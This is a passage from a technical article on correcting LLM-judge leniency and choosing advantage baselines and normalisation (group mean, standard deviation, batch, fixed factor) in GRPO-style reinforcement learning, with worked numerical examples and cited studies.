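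Zhou and colleagues reduced this gap to 11.6 points by subtracting an offset for each language, although they estimated and tested the offsets on the same data. Some of the gap remained because the spread of scores also differed by language. Items that scored unusually high or low in particular languages accounted for 18.8 percent of the remaining score variance.

The offset for each language was its average score minus the overall average. This works only because every language had the same content. In a normal training set, subtracting each topic's average would remove real differences in difficulty along with the leniency. The correction also depends on correct language labels. When Zhou and colleagues put an English frame around Hindi safety prompts, a language detector labeled 44 percent of them as English. Applying the English cutoff to the mixed prompts raised acceptance from 50 to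 75 percent.

Few studies measure leniency by topic or task type while controlling for quality. The four English essay sets come closest, although their rubrics differ too. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measured how scores on 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks change when an answer gains a cue such as extra length or a claim of authority. The change varied in size by subject, so a judge's biases may vary by topic, but this doesn't show how generous the judge is on each one. A developer who needs offsets for emails, proofs and code will probably have to measure them.

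### Correcting many groups at once

Separate offsets become awkward when groups overlap. A response might be about law, in Hindi and unusually long, and each of these could affect its score. *Multicalibration* is a way to correct a judge on many such groups at once. It requires that

average of (human label − judge's score) ≈ 0, for every group and every band of scores

The score bands matter because a judge could be too generous with weak contracts and too harsh with strong ones, and these errors would cancel out in an overall offset.

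*A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) applied this idea to judges that compare two responses. The label is 1 if people prefer the first response and 0 if they prefer the second, and the score is the judge's confidence that the first is better. The method, CallM, learns corrections from human preferences, using the judge's confidence and a numerical representation of how the responses differ. It can therefore find some biased groups without being given a list of them.

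Across five datasets, CallM typically reduced calibration error by about 64 percent for groups based on response order, 60 percent for length and 46 percent for whether the responses came from the judge's own model family. Accuracy rose by about 4.6 percentage points on average. Giving CallM the group labels reduced the errors further.

Whether these gains extend to graded scores is unknown, and the study leaves that question to future work. The definition carries over easily, with a human rating as the label and the judge's rating as the score. The results transfer less easily, because a topic's offset affects both responses in a pair equally, so it cancels. CallM's representation also subtracts one response's features from the other's, which suppresses what they share, including much of their topic. A version for graded scores would need to keep this shared information.

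The accuracy gains also came from changing which response the judge preferred, and correcting a topic offset can't change that. Corrections based on features such as length could reorder responses to the same prompt, so they could affect training even after the group mean is subtracted.

Graded multicalibration would also need many human ratings. Collecting 30 ratings for each combination of ten topics and five score bands would take 1,500 ratings, and also grouping by language or length would take more. Methods that share information between groups can work with fewer, but CallM's guarantees still weaken for rare groups.

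## Subtracting each prompt's mean score

Subtracting the group mean removes the leniency offset without measuring it, so the emails and proofs in the running example end up with identical scores. A number subtracted from a score to produce an advantage is called a *baseline*.

In on-policy training, where the current policy writes the responses it learns from, skipping this step makes the update noisier but doesn't change the expected update. Contrary to a common claim, leniency therefore doesn't bias the policy, on average, toward topics the judge scores generously.

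### Why an offset cancels on average

For one prompt, let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y, and let ∇ be the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. The expected gradient of the log-probability is

Σ π(y) ∇log π(y) = Σ ∇π(y) = ∇ Σ π(y) = ∇1 = 0

The first step holds because ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y)/π(y). The last step holds because the probabilities always sum to 1. If the judge adds c points to every score for the prompt, the expected update changes by c × 0 = 0. Han and Hu (2026) show in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* that the same argument allows any baseline that is independent of the response being scored, including one calculated from the other responses in the group.

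Suppose a policy has one parameter and produces a good response half the time and a poor one half the time. The gradient of the log-probability is 0.5 for the good response and −0.5 for the poor one. With scores of 1 and 0, their contributions to the update are 0.5 and 0, which average 0.25. If a more lenient judge adds seven points to both scores, the contributions become 4 and −3.5. The average is still 0.25, but the standard deviation of a single contribution rises from 0.25 to 3.75, so estimating the gradient equally well would take 225 times as many responses.

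Han and Hu derive the noise for any baseline. If m is the expected score minus the baseline, the variance of the estimated gradient increases by

(m² × average squared gradient length + 2m × covariance of score and squared gradient length) / number of responses

Here, "the gradient" means the gradient of the response's log-probability. When the leftover offset is large, the first term dominates, so doubling the offset roughly quadruples the added variance.

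### Batch mean against group mean

One simple baseline is the mean of all scores in the batch, which is 5.81 in the running example. The table compares it with three baselines calculated separately for each prompt.

| Baseline | A: Emails | B: Proofs | C: Code reviews | D: Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch mean | 2.19, 3.19, 3.19, 4.19 | −4.81, −3.81, −3.81, −2.81 | −3.81, −1.81, 0.19, 2.19 | 1.19, 1.19, 1.19, 2.19 |
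| Group mean | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 |
| Leave-one-out mean | −1.33, 0, 0, 1.33 | −1.33, 0, 0, 1.33 | −4, −1.33, 1.33, 4 | −0.33, −0.33, −0.33, 1 |
| Group median | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −1, 0, 0, 1 | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 0, 0, 0, 1 |

Subtracting the batch mean makes the update push up the probability of every email, even the worst, and push down the probability of every proof, even the best. These pushes cancel over many samples, because a response the policy writes often also gets pushed often, but they don't cancel in a single step with four emails. If gradient length is unrelated to score, subtracting the batch mean instead of the group mean makes the average squared contribution 21 times as large for the emails and 30 times as large for the proofs.

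The group mean is noisy because it comes from only a few scores. Under the same simplification, and when the signal is weak relative to the noise, using the group mean instead of the exact mean multiplies the gradient's variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the group size. This is an increase of 33 percent for groups of four and 14 percent for groups of eight. The group mean therefore gives lower variance than the batch mean when the between-prompt share of score variance exceeds 1/G, or 25 percent for groups of four. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski measured shares well above this, from 46 to 60 percent, for two Claude judges.

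Even the exact mean isn't always the best baseline. In an example from *ABC* (2026) with two responses scored 1 and 0, subtracting the exact mean increases the variance whenever the policy writes the better response more than two thirds of the time. At 90 percent, the variance is 64 times as large as with no baseline. The rare poor response has a much larger gradient than the common good one, so the best baseline is close to the poor response's score. *KL for a KL* (2026) derives the best baseline for the general case, which is the average score weighted by each response's squared gradient length.

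This is a weak argument against centering judge scores, because they are usually far from zero. If the scores in the counterexample were 8 and 7, subtracting the mean would reduce the standard deviation of the gradient by a factor of almost nine. Han and Hu do expect the mean to differ somewhat from the best baseline in language-model training, because longer responses have larger gradients and often earn higher rewards. The best baseline would then be above the mean.

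*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested the theory by replacing the group mean with a constant 0 or 1 in strictly on-policy training on science questions. Accuracy was comparable to training with the group mean, with either 8 or 1,024 training examples. The rewards were 0 or 1, so neither constant could be more than one point from the mean. The test therefore doesn't show that training would tolerate offsets several times as large as the spread within a group.

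### Where offsets do bias the update

Any rule that compares raw scores across prompts lets leniency through, such as the filter described earlier that discards prompts with low mean scores.

Off-policy training, in which an older policy or a different version of the current one wrote the responses, can also turn an offset into a bias. Algorithms correct for the mismatch by multiplying each response's contribution by the *importance ratio*, its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that wrote it. With exact ratios, offsets still cancel because the weighted gradients average to zero. But the ratios can become very large, so many algorithms cap them, and then the average is no longer zero and the offsets don't cancel.

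Suppose an older policy wrote the good and poor responses equally often, and the current policy writes the good one 80 percent of the time. The ratios of current to older probability are 1.6 for the good response and 0.4 for the poor one. If the ratios are capped at 1.2 and the scores are 1 and 0, the expected update is 0.12, which correctly favors the good response. With scores of 8 and 7, it is −0.16, so the policy learns to write the good response less often. Subtracting the older policy's average score of 7.5 raises the expected update to 0.14.

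*Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes this effect in general. With capped ratios, a negative baseline keeps the policy close to the one that generated the data, while a positive baseline makes it more deterministic. Uncorrected leniency in a judge acts like a negative baseline, so it could control how freely the policy changes on each topic. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) analyzes AsymRE, a method that deliberately sets the baseline below the group mean to give more weight to high-scoring responses and less to another policy's failures.

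Clipping in PPO (proximal policy optimization), the algorithm GRPO is based on, has a related effect. *Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that PPO moves a response's ratio, its new probability divided by its old one, toward 1 + ε if its advantage is positive and toward 1 − ε if it is negative, then stops. The small constant ε limits the change. With ε = 0.2 and the batch mean as baseline, PPO would push all four emails toward 1.2 times their old probability and all four proofs toward 0.8 times. With group means, it would raise only the best response in each group and lower only the worst. Clipping has no effect on the first update from a batch, when all the ratios are 1, so it matters only if the algorithm makes several updates from the same batch.

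Training that is nominally on-policy can also be slightly off-policy. Han and Hu note that many systems generate responses with one program and compute gradients with another, and the two programs can assign different probabilities to the same text.

Subtracting the group mean cancels a constant offset exactly, even with capped ratios, because the scores and their mean shift by the same amount. Han and Hu find another bias, unrelated to leniency, when the algorithm caps a separate ratio for each token. The average weighted gradient then varies between responses and can correlate with the score. They recommend also subtracting, at each token, the average weighted gradient over all possible next tokens.

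### Leave-one-out means and medians

The leave-one-out mean compares each response with the average of the others in its group. It is independent of the response's own score, so it leaves the expected gradient unchanged. The ordinary group mean includes that score, but the two differ only by a constant factor, as Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove in two lines. Let S be a response's score, b the mean of the other G − 1 scores and M the group mean. Then

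M = (S + (G − 1) × b) / G

S − M = ((G − 1) / G) × (S − b)

With four responses, the factor is 3/4, so an email's leave-one-out advantage of 1.33 becomes 1. If all groups are the same size, a slightly higher learning rate compensates. If some judge calls fail and leave groups of different sizes, the leave-one-out mean is safer, because the ordinary mean would scale groups of two by 1/2 and groups of eight by 7/8. GRPO also divides the centered score by the group standard deviation, an effect that changing the learning rate alone can't reproduce.

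The median gives the same advantages as the mean for three of the four prompts. For the summaries it is 7, so the response with an 8 gets an advantage of 1 and the other three get 0. Ao and colleagues give a theoretical reason to consider the median. If a new policy may change each response's probability by at most a fraction ε, the best one makes every response above the median more likely and every response below it less likely, because the total probability must stay at 1. This requires a score that splits the responses evenly, which often doesn't exist when scores are tied, as they are for the summaries. For such cases they use a smoothed median, and they say the mean can replace it to save computation.

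A median that includes the response's own score also isn't a rescaled leave-one-out baseline, so it can change the expected update.

### Baselines for a single response

With one response per prompt, the group mean equals the score, so the advantage is always zero. PPO instead uses a *value function*, a second network trained to predict the score, as the baseline. When trained on judge scores, this network learns the combined effect of difficulty and leniency, and the baseline works without separating the two.

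The usefulness of a value function depends on how well it predicts the prompts' means. In the running example, the average squared advantage is 5.4 times as large with the batch mean as with group means. Hasanaliyev and colleagues' best linear predictor of reward-model averages explained 59 percent of the variance between prompts. A value function that explained as much would reduce the ratio from 5.4 to 2.8.

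*Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) warns that value functions are unstable to train and usually as large as the policy. It also criticizes group means for requiring several responses per prompt and being noisy in small groups. *Le Critique* (2026) calculates that for right-or-wrong rewards, going from 8 to 16 responses reduces the standard error of the leave-one-out mean only from 0.19 to 0.13 at the success rate where the error is largest. If the batch size is fixed, doubling the responses per prompt also halves the number of different prompts. A value function can update its prediction as the response unfolds, while a group mean gives every token the same baseline.

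*BASIS* (2026) treats PPO, GRPO and REINFORCE++ as different ways of constructing a baseline to reduce variance. For a judge with large offsets, the baseline mainly needs to follow each prompt's mean.

### What subtraction loses

After subtraction, every group has an average advantage of zero, so the advantages can't show whether the policy is improving. Developers need to keep the raw scores for that.

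The advantages also look the same for a group of excellent responses and a group of terrible ones. If the proofs in the running example were all wrong, the one that scored 3 would still get an advantage of 1. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed response should never get a positive advantage, and says this problem is common early in training and on difficult tasks. Its example is a judge that gives partial credit on tasks with objectively correct answers.

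Making the least bad proof more likely raises the expected score, and a different constant baseline would have the same expected effect, so the objection to mean subtraction here is weaker than it first appears. The objection is more serious if the judge's distinctions between failures are meaningless, such as when it gives a wrong proof extra credit for confident writing. One possible remedy is to keep the baseline from falling below a passing score, but that score must mean the same thing on every prompt. A floor of 5 would make all four proofs in the running example less likely, even though we have assumed that they are about as good as the emails.

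In very small groups, all the responses may get the same score, which leaves no training signal once the mean is subtracted. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports training models on grade-school mathematics with right-or-wrong rewards. With four responses per prompt, 69 percent of the groups logged from one run had identical rewards. Subtracting the group mean gave 28.4 percent accuracy, while comparing each reward with a fixed reference gave 73.8 percent. With eight responses, the gap narrowed to 81.7 versus 85.8 percent. A graded judge produces fewer groups with identical scores, and a fixed reference would reintroduce the judge's leniency, so the fixed reference's advantage may not carry over to graded scores.

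The cancellation argument also assumes that a response's score doesn't depend on the other responses in its group. This assumption fails when a judge ranks the whole group together or when responses earn a bonus for differing from the rest. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) gives an example in which the reward is quality multiplied by a diversity bonus. With two responses per group, a pair of different good answers and a pair of identical good answers both get zero advantage, so training doesn't encourage the policy to produce the different pair.

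### The bias in mixed groups

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* that group means produce advantages that are too low on hard prompts and too high on easy ones. Their claim covers only *mixed groups*, which contain at least one correct and one incorrect response, so it does not contradict the leave-one-out proof. Other groups have zero advantages and contribute nothing to the update. Bay and Yearick estimate that 44 percent of groups would have zero advantages with eight responses per prompt on Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured success rates.

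If a prompt's success rate is p, the average success rate among its mixed groups is

(p − p^G) / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G)

The denominator is the probability that a group is mixed. For p = 0.1 and eight responses, the formula gives 0.176. Leaving out the groups with no correct responses makes the prompt look easier than it is, so the baseline is too high and the advantages are too low by 0.076 on average. For p = 0.9, the advantages are too high by the same amount, and at p = 0.5 the error is zero.

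The expected update over all groups is still correct, apart from the factor of 7/8. For the single-parameter policy in the earlier examples, the true gradient at p = 0.1 is 0.09. Mixed groups give an average of 0.138 and the others give zero. Because 57 percent of groups are mixed, the overall average is 0.079, which is 7/8 of 0.09. A revised version of the paper accordingly describes the bias as conditional on mixed groups.

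Selection could still affect training if an algorithm resamples the same prompt until it gets a mixed group. A prompt with p = 0.1 then gets about 1.76 times its normal weight, while the weight of one with p = 0.5 barely changes. Replacing discarded groups with new, randomly chosen prompts avoids this because it raises the expected weight of all prompts equally.

Yang and colleagues propose a correction called HA-DW, which compares each group's success rate with a running average for the policy. On prompts that seem harder than average, it enlarges positive advantages and shrinks negative ones, and on easier prompts it does the reverse. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.5 to 48.7 percent. Without the correction, using 16 responses per prompt instead of 8 gave 47.0 percent. The gains were significant across five runs,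 but they may not have come from correcting the conditional bias, because HA-DW also changes the balance between prompts and worked best when it multiplied all advantages by a further 1.3 to 1.5.

Only part of the theory applies to graded scores. Yang and colleagues prove that the average error in the advantages is the prompt's expected score minus the expected group mean among the groups that the algorithm keeps. If scores are continuous and the algorithm keeps every group, this is zero. An error can appear if judges round their scores or if the algorithm discards groups with little spread, and its direction depends on the score distribution. Suppose the judge gives 90 percent of summaries a 7 and the rest an 8, so the expected score is 7.1. If the algorithm keeps only groups of four that contain both scores, their average is 7.29, and the advantages are too low on average. If the rarer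 score were 6 instead of 8, they would be too high. In both cases, the direction of the error doesn't indicate whether the prompt is hard.

Applying HA-DW directly to judge scores would also let leniency affect the update again. Suppose the running average in the example equals the batch mean and all scores are divided by 10. HA-DW would treat the emails as easy and multiply the best email's advantage by 0.73. It would treat the proofs as hard and multiply the best proof's advantage by 1.46. The best proof's advantage would then be twice the best email's, although the two were equal after subtracting the group means.

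## What dividing by the group standard deviation does to judge scores

Subtracting the group mean removes the judge's leniency offset, but the scores in some groups remain much more spread out than in others. GRPO evens out these differences with one more step:

GRPO advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

The table shows the effect on the running example. A prompt's *share of the update* is the sum of its responses' squared advantages divided by the sum for the whole batch, which roughly measures the prompt's influence on the policy.

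| Prompt | Mean subtracted | Share of the update | Also divided | Share of the update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Emails | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 8% | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | 25% |
| B: Proofs | −1, 0, 0, 1 | 8% | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 | 25% |
| C: Code reviews | −3, −1, 1, 3 | 81% | −1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 | 25% |
| D: Summaries | −0.25, −0.25, −0.25, 0.75 | 3% | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 | 25% |

After division, the squared advantages in every group add up to the number of responses, so all four prompts have equal shares of the total and the code reviews no longer dominate. But the summary that scored 8 now has the largest advantage in the batch, 1.73, compared with 1.34 for the code review that scored 8, even though the summary is 0.75 points above its group mean and the code review is 3 points above its own.

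The highest possible advantage in a group of four is √3, or about 1.73, and a response gets it whenever it beats three others that are tied, however small the gap. The best summary would get 1.73 whether it scored 7.1 or 10. Some software computes the standard deviation with G − 1 instead of G in the denominator, which makes every advantage in a group of four 13 percent smaller but doesn't change this pattern.

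### The case for dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that dividing by the group standard deviation creates a "question-level difficulty bias". When rewards are simply right or wrong, nearly all responses to a very easy or very hard question get the same reward, so the standard deviation is small and dividing by it gives the question more weight. Reinforcement learning algorithms often divide advantages by a standard deviation, but they usually compute it over the whole batch, so they scale every prompt equally.

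Their alternative, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), stops after subtracting the mean. It also removes a second division in GRPO, by the length of the response. Leaving out clipping and other penalties, the two updates for one prompt are

GRPO: (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/lengthᵢ) × Σₜ ((Sᵢ − M)/σ) × ∇log π(token t of response i)

Dr. GRPO: (1/G) × Σᵢ (1/L) × Σₜ (Sᵢ − M) × ∇log π(token t of response i)

Here Sᵢ is the score of response i, M is the group mean, σ is the group standard deviation and L is a constant, such as the maximum response length. Dividing by each response's own length makes the penalty per token smaller for a long wrong answer than for a short one, which could encourage long wrong answers.

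Liu and colleagues tested Dr. GRPO on mathematics questions with rewards of 0 or 1, and they removed both divisions together. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of dividing by the standard deviation, and it doesn't cover graded scores.

### Right-or-wrong rewards

If k of the G responses are correct, the standard deviation is √(k(G − k))/G. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (Fatemi, Rafiee et al., 2025) shows that the GRPO advantage is then √((G − k)/k) for a correct response and −√(k/(G − k)) for an incorrect one. The advantages are 2.65 and −0.38 when one of eight responses is correct, and 1 and −1 when four are.

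*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, explains the objection by saying that division makes nearly unanimous groups "louder" than contested ones. Compared with subtracting the mean alone, division does raise their relative weight. But contested groups still produce the largest updates, as Bay and Yearick prove with an identity:

update = σ × (average gradient of the correct responses − average gradient of the incorrect ones)

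Each of the k correct responses has an advantage of (1 − M)/σ. Since k/G = M, adding up their contributions and dividing by G gives M(1 − M)/σ times their average gradient. The incorrect responses contribute −M(1 − M)/σ times their own average gradient. For rewards of 0 and 1, M(1 − M) equals σ², so the multiplier is σ. If the advantages weren't divided by σ, it would be σ².

In a group of eight, σ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for a split of seven to one. The multiplier is therefore larger for the even split with or without division, but division reduces the ratio between the two multipliers from 2.3 to 1.5.

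Both groups have the same share of the update after division. This is consistent with the identity because squared advantages also count random variation. The gradient from one correct response is noisier than the average over four, so the seven-to-one split gives an update with as much noise as the even split but a less consistent direction.

In large groups, division also changes the objective. If p is the success rate on a prompt, the expected update becomes the gradient of p, divided by √(p(1 − p)). This equals the gradient of 2 arcsin √p, so GRPO maximizes the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. An increase from 5 to 10 percent on one prompt then counts 1.9 times as much as an increase from 50 to 55 percent on another.

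*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025), which Bay and Yearick credit for this result, shows for a related reward that the transformed objective has the same optimum as the original. But training may take a different path to that optimum. For very large groups on the Big-Math problems, Bay and Yearick calculate that problems with success rates below 10 or above 90 percent contribute 13.9 percent of the gradient without division and 24.7 percent with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, the share rose only from 14.3 to 17.0 percent, because these problems often produce groups with identical rewards.

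### What the standard deviation of graded scores contains

For right-or-wrong rewards, the standard deviation depends only on the success rate, so it makes sense to call the effect a difficulty bias. But a judge's scores for a group of emails may have a small standard deviation because the emails are equally good, because the judge uses little of its scale for emails, or because several scores have reached the maximum of 10.

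Ignoring the limits of the scale, and assuming that noise is unrelated to quality, the model of a judge score gives

group variance ≈ spread factor² × variance of true quality + noise variance

If there were no noise, the GRPO advantage would be

(quality − average quality) / standard deviation of quality

The spread factor is gone, but so is the information about how much the responses really differ.

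The main reason to divide is to remove the spread factor. Suppose the judge gives 2 points per unit of quality on the code reviews in the running example, so the responses scoring 2, 4, 6 and 8 are one unit apart. On another code review prompt, it gives only 1 point per unit, and four responses of the same quality score 3.5, 4.5, 5.5 and 6.5. If we subtract only the mean, the first prompt has four times as much influence as the second, even though the policy has equally much to learn from both. After division, the two sets of advantages are identical. *CatalyticMLLM* (2026), which describes a language model for catalyst research, gives this reason for dividing, saying that it reduces the effect of reward scales that differ between prompts.

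Rubric length can change the spread factor in the same way. As calculated earlier, one missed item costs 1.43 points on an equally weighted seven-item rubric and 0.5 points on a twenty-item one. If half the responses to each prompt miss one item and the rest miss none, subtracting the mean gives advantages of ±0.71 for the short rubric and ±0.25 for the long one. The short-rubric prompt has about eight times the influence. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the advantages ±1 for both. This is an improvement if items on the two rubrics are equally important, but not if each item on the short rubric covers a larger part of the task.

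If the judge gives 1 point per unit on both prompts, the responses that scored 2, 4, 6 and 8 really are two units apart, and dividing by the standard deviation would discard useful information by giving the two prompts equal weight.

A developer who has measured the spread factor with anchors can divide by it instead of the group standard deviation and keep the real differences in quality. Sunkavalli found that judges compressed the scale on some sets of essays but not on others, which suggests that spread factors vary. The finding doesn't show how much of the variation between groups in a training batch comes from differences in spread factors.

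### How division magnifies noise

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, extend Liu and colleagues' objection to cover graded scores. They treat each score as the response's true value plus noise. Dividing by the group standard deviation makes every prompt contribute the same total variance to the update, whether that variance is mostly signal or mostly noise.

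Suppose a policy answers two prompts, one asking for a business plan and the other for a thank-you note, and the judge's noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 points on both. The true quality of the policy's responses has a standard deviation of 2 points for the business plans and 0.25 points for the thank-you notes.

| | Business plans | Thank-you notes |
|---|---|---|
| Variance from true quality | 4 | 0.0625 |
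| Variance from noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Noise as a share of the variance | 6% | 80% |
| Share of the update, mean subtracted | 93% | 7% |
| Share of the update, also divided | 50% | 50% |

With only the mean subtracted, noise accounts for 11 percent of the two prompts' summed squared advantages. With division, it accounts for 43 percent.

Dividing by the group standard deviation does harm by giving the unreliable thank-you note prompt as much weight as the reliable one. It doesn't make the thank-you notes' scores less reliable, since it divides signal and noise by the same number. Lowering the learning rate can't correct this weighting, because it would reduce the influence of both prompts equally.

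Li and colleagues conclude that division helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and close together. They left it out of their own method, and their training results with a reward model favored that choice. Reliable scores make division safer, but it helps only if the differences in spread come from how the judge uses the scale. Even if the judge had no noise, the business plans would differ eight times as much as the thank-you notes, and division would treat the two prompts as equally informative.

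### How large the noise can be

Noise of half a point is realistic. In *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) had three judges use a 1-to-10 scale to score 60 travel plans for groups of two to eight people. They also made 55 versions of each plan that kept its content but changed the wording, the formatting or the order of its sections. A consistent judge would give every version of a plan the same score.

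For plans of medium and high quality, the scores of the different versions had a standard deviation of about 0.8 to 1.1 points, depending on the number of travelers. When the judges rescored identical text, the standard deviation was 0.5 to 0.8 points. One judge, Gemini-3-Flash, always gave identical text the same score, but its score for one plan rose from 3.5 to 5.5 when only the order of the travelers changed. Weighing the needs of several people may be unusually difficult for a judge, so noise could be lower on simpler tasks.

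In a response group, such errors look like differences in quality, because each response has its own wording and layout. Repeated calls therefore give only a lower bound on the noise in the group standard deviation.

### Very small gaps

Averaging repeated judge calls produces finer scores, and dividing by the group standard deviation can greatly enlarge the small gaps between them. With whole-number scores and groups of four, the smallest nonzero standard deviation is 0.43, so division multiplies a gap by at most 2.3. If each score is the average of ten calls, three responses might get 7.0 and the fourth 7.1. The standard deviation is then 0.043, and division multiplies the gap by 23.

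*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) analyzes a similar case in which a language model recommends lists of items. The reward depends on the fraction of people who named an item. If only one list in a group contains an item that anyone named, and one person out of 40 named it, that list gets the same advantage as if all 40 had. The paper describes this 40-fold amplification of one person's vote as a worst case. With rewards of 0 or 1 and groups of eight, by contrast, the scaling from division varies by a factor of at most 1.51 between groups that contain both rewards. Training with averaged rewards and division became unstable in one run but worked in another that also controlled response length.

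Many programs add a small constant to the denominator. *CatalyticMLLM* adds a small constant to the variance before taking the square root, to avoid dividing by zero. The constant doesn't limit the amplification of small gaps unless it is similar in size to the variance of the scores.

*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* points out that in groups of two, the extreme case, division keeps only the sign of the difference between the scores. Scores of 7 and 8 become −1 and 1, and so do scores of 2 and 8. The same paper calculates that in larger groups with a reward for diverse answers, division can shift the probabilities at which training settles by up to 0.19. The shift rises and falls irregularly with group size.

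### How often noise reverses an advantage

Division never changes the sign of an advantage, but it can give a large weight to one that has the wrong sign. This happens when noise puts an above-average response below the group mean, or a below-average one above it. For a response whose true quality is one standard deviation from the group mean, Zheng and colleagues show that

probability of the correct sign = Φ(√R / √(1 − 1/G))

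R is the variance of true quality, measured in score points, divided by the noise variance. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The term √(1 − 1/G) appears because a response's own noise also enters the group mean, so subtracting the mean removes a little of it. The formula assumes each response has independent, normally distributed noise.

With groups of eight, the probability that the sign is correct is 98 percent when R is 4, 86 percent when R is 1 and 78 percent when R is 0.5. In the earlier example, R is 16 for the business plans, so the sign is almost always correct. R is 0.25 for the thank-you notes, so the sign is correct 70 percent of the time.

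Zheng and colleagues call these figures optimistic, because most responses are within one standard deviation of the mean and because judges also make systematic errors. They add that noise may be correlated among responses to the same prompt. This is less of a concern, because subtracting the mean cancels any error that affects the whole group equally.

The average over all responses has a simple formula if true quality is also normally distributed:

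average probability of the correct sign = 1/2 + arctan(√R)/π

This gives 92 percent for the business plans and 65 percent for the thank-you notes. Most of the wrong signs for business plans belong to responses near the mean, whose advantages are small. About a third of the signs for the thank-you notes are wrong, and division makes the notes' advantages as large on average as those of the business plans. If the judge also systematically prefers something such as a certain layout, division amplifies the effect of that preference most on prompts where the responses hardly differ in quality.

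### Division under a KL penalty

Many training runs penalize the policy for moving away from a *reference policy*, usually the same model before reinforcement learning. The penalty is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two policies' response probabilities differ, multiplied by a constant β. Liu and colleagues explain that developers usually include the penalty with a learned reward model, because the reward model is accurate only for responses like those in its training data. Developers leave it out when a fixed rule checks the answers. A prompted judge can also score unusual responses unreliably, which is a similar reason to keep the penalty.

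For one prompt, the policy π maximizes

Σ π(y) × [S(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]

where S(y) is the score of response y and π_ref is the reference policy. The best policy is

π\*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(S(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for the score, which gives S(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into

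β log Z − β × Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π\*(y))

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π\*, which is zero when the two are equal and positive otherwise. The objective is therefore highest when π equals π\*.

If the judge adds c points to every score for the prompt, every exp(S(y)/β) and Z are multiplied by the same factor, exp(c/β). This leniency offset therefore doesn't change the best policy, with or without mean subtraction.

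Dividing the scores by a fixed σ changes the exponent to S(y)/(βσ), as if the prompt had a penalty of βσ instead of β. In the running example, the penalty becomes 2.24β for the code reviews and 0.43β for the summaries.

Suppose β is 0.5, the reference policy generates two responses equally often, and one of them scores a point higher. Without division, the best policy generates the better response 88 percent of the time. Dividing by the standard deviation of the code review scores lowers this to 71 percent, while dividing by that of the summary scores raises it to 99 percent.

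Dividing by the group standard deviation can be useful if the spread factor differs between prompts. Doubling the spread factor has the same effect as halving β, and division removes that effect. But division also loosens the penalty where responses differ little in quality. The penalty becomes 2.06β for the business plans and 0.56β for the thank-you notes. The policy is then freest to move away from the reference on the thank-you notes, where 80 percent of the score variance is noise.

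The calculation applies to the usual form of GRPO, in which the KL penalty is separate from the advantage. Some implementations instead subtract the penalty from the score before normalizing. Dividing by σ then scales both equally, so for a fixed σ the optimum doesn't change.

In real training, σ changes with the policy. On a right-or-wrong task with β = 1, where the reference policy succeeds half the time, the best success rate without division is 73 percent. Dividing by the initial standard deviation of 0.5 raises it to 88 percent. But at 88 percent the standard deviation is only 0.32, and dividing by this smaller number weakens the penalty further. The success rate would keep climbing toward 100 percent with very large groups, but with groups of eight it settles at about 91 percent, because more and more groups contain only correct answers and give every answer an advantage of zero.

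When every response in a group has the same score, only the KL penalty affects the policy. Fatemi and colleagues saw this when they trained a small reasoning model with GRPO on four problems it couldn't solve. The model's responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because shorter responses have a smaller KL penalty.

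## Choosing the denominator: group, batch, fixed or none

After subtracting the group mean, a developer can divide the result by the group standard deviation, divide it by another number or leave it undivided. This choice determines how much weight a group with close scores, like the summaries in the running example, gets relative to a group with widely spread scores, like the code reviews.

Training experiments have had mixed results on how much the choice of denominator matters. Dropping the group standard deviation mostly helped when a reward model or a judge gave graded scores, but several experiments with right-or-wrong rewards found little difference. Only one small experiment below compares denominators on scores that come largely from a judge.

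### Five options

Let S be a response's score, M the group mean, σ_group the group standard deviation and σ_batch the batch standard deviation. The options are

group scaling: (S − M) / σ_group

batch scaling: (S − M) / σ_batch

no division: S − M

fixed factor: k × (S − M)

group scaling with a floor: (S − M) / (σ_group + c)

The table gives the advantage of the top response to each prompt in the running example, where σ_batch is 1.24 points.

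| Option | Best email or proof | Best code review | Best summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group scaling | 1.41 | 1.34 | 1.73 |
| Batch scaling | 0.80 | 2.41 | 0.60 |
| No division | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Fixed factor, k = 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.80 | 0.45 |
| Group scaling with a floor, c = 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.10 | 0.80 |

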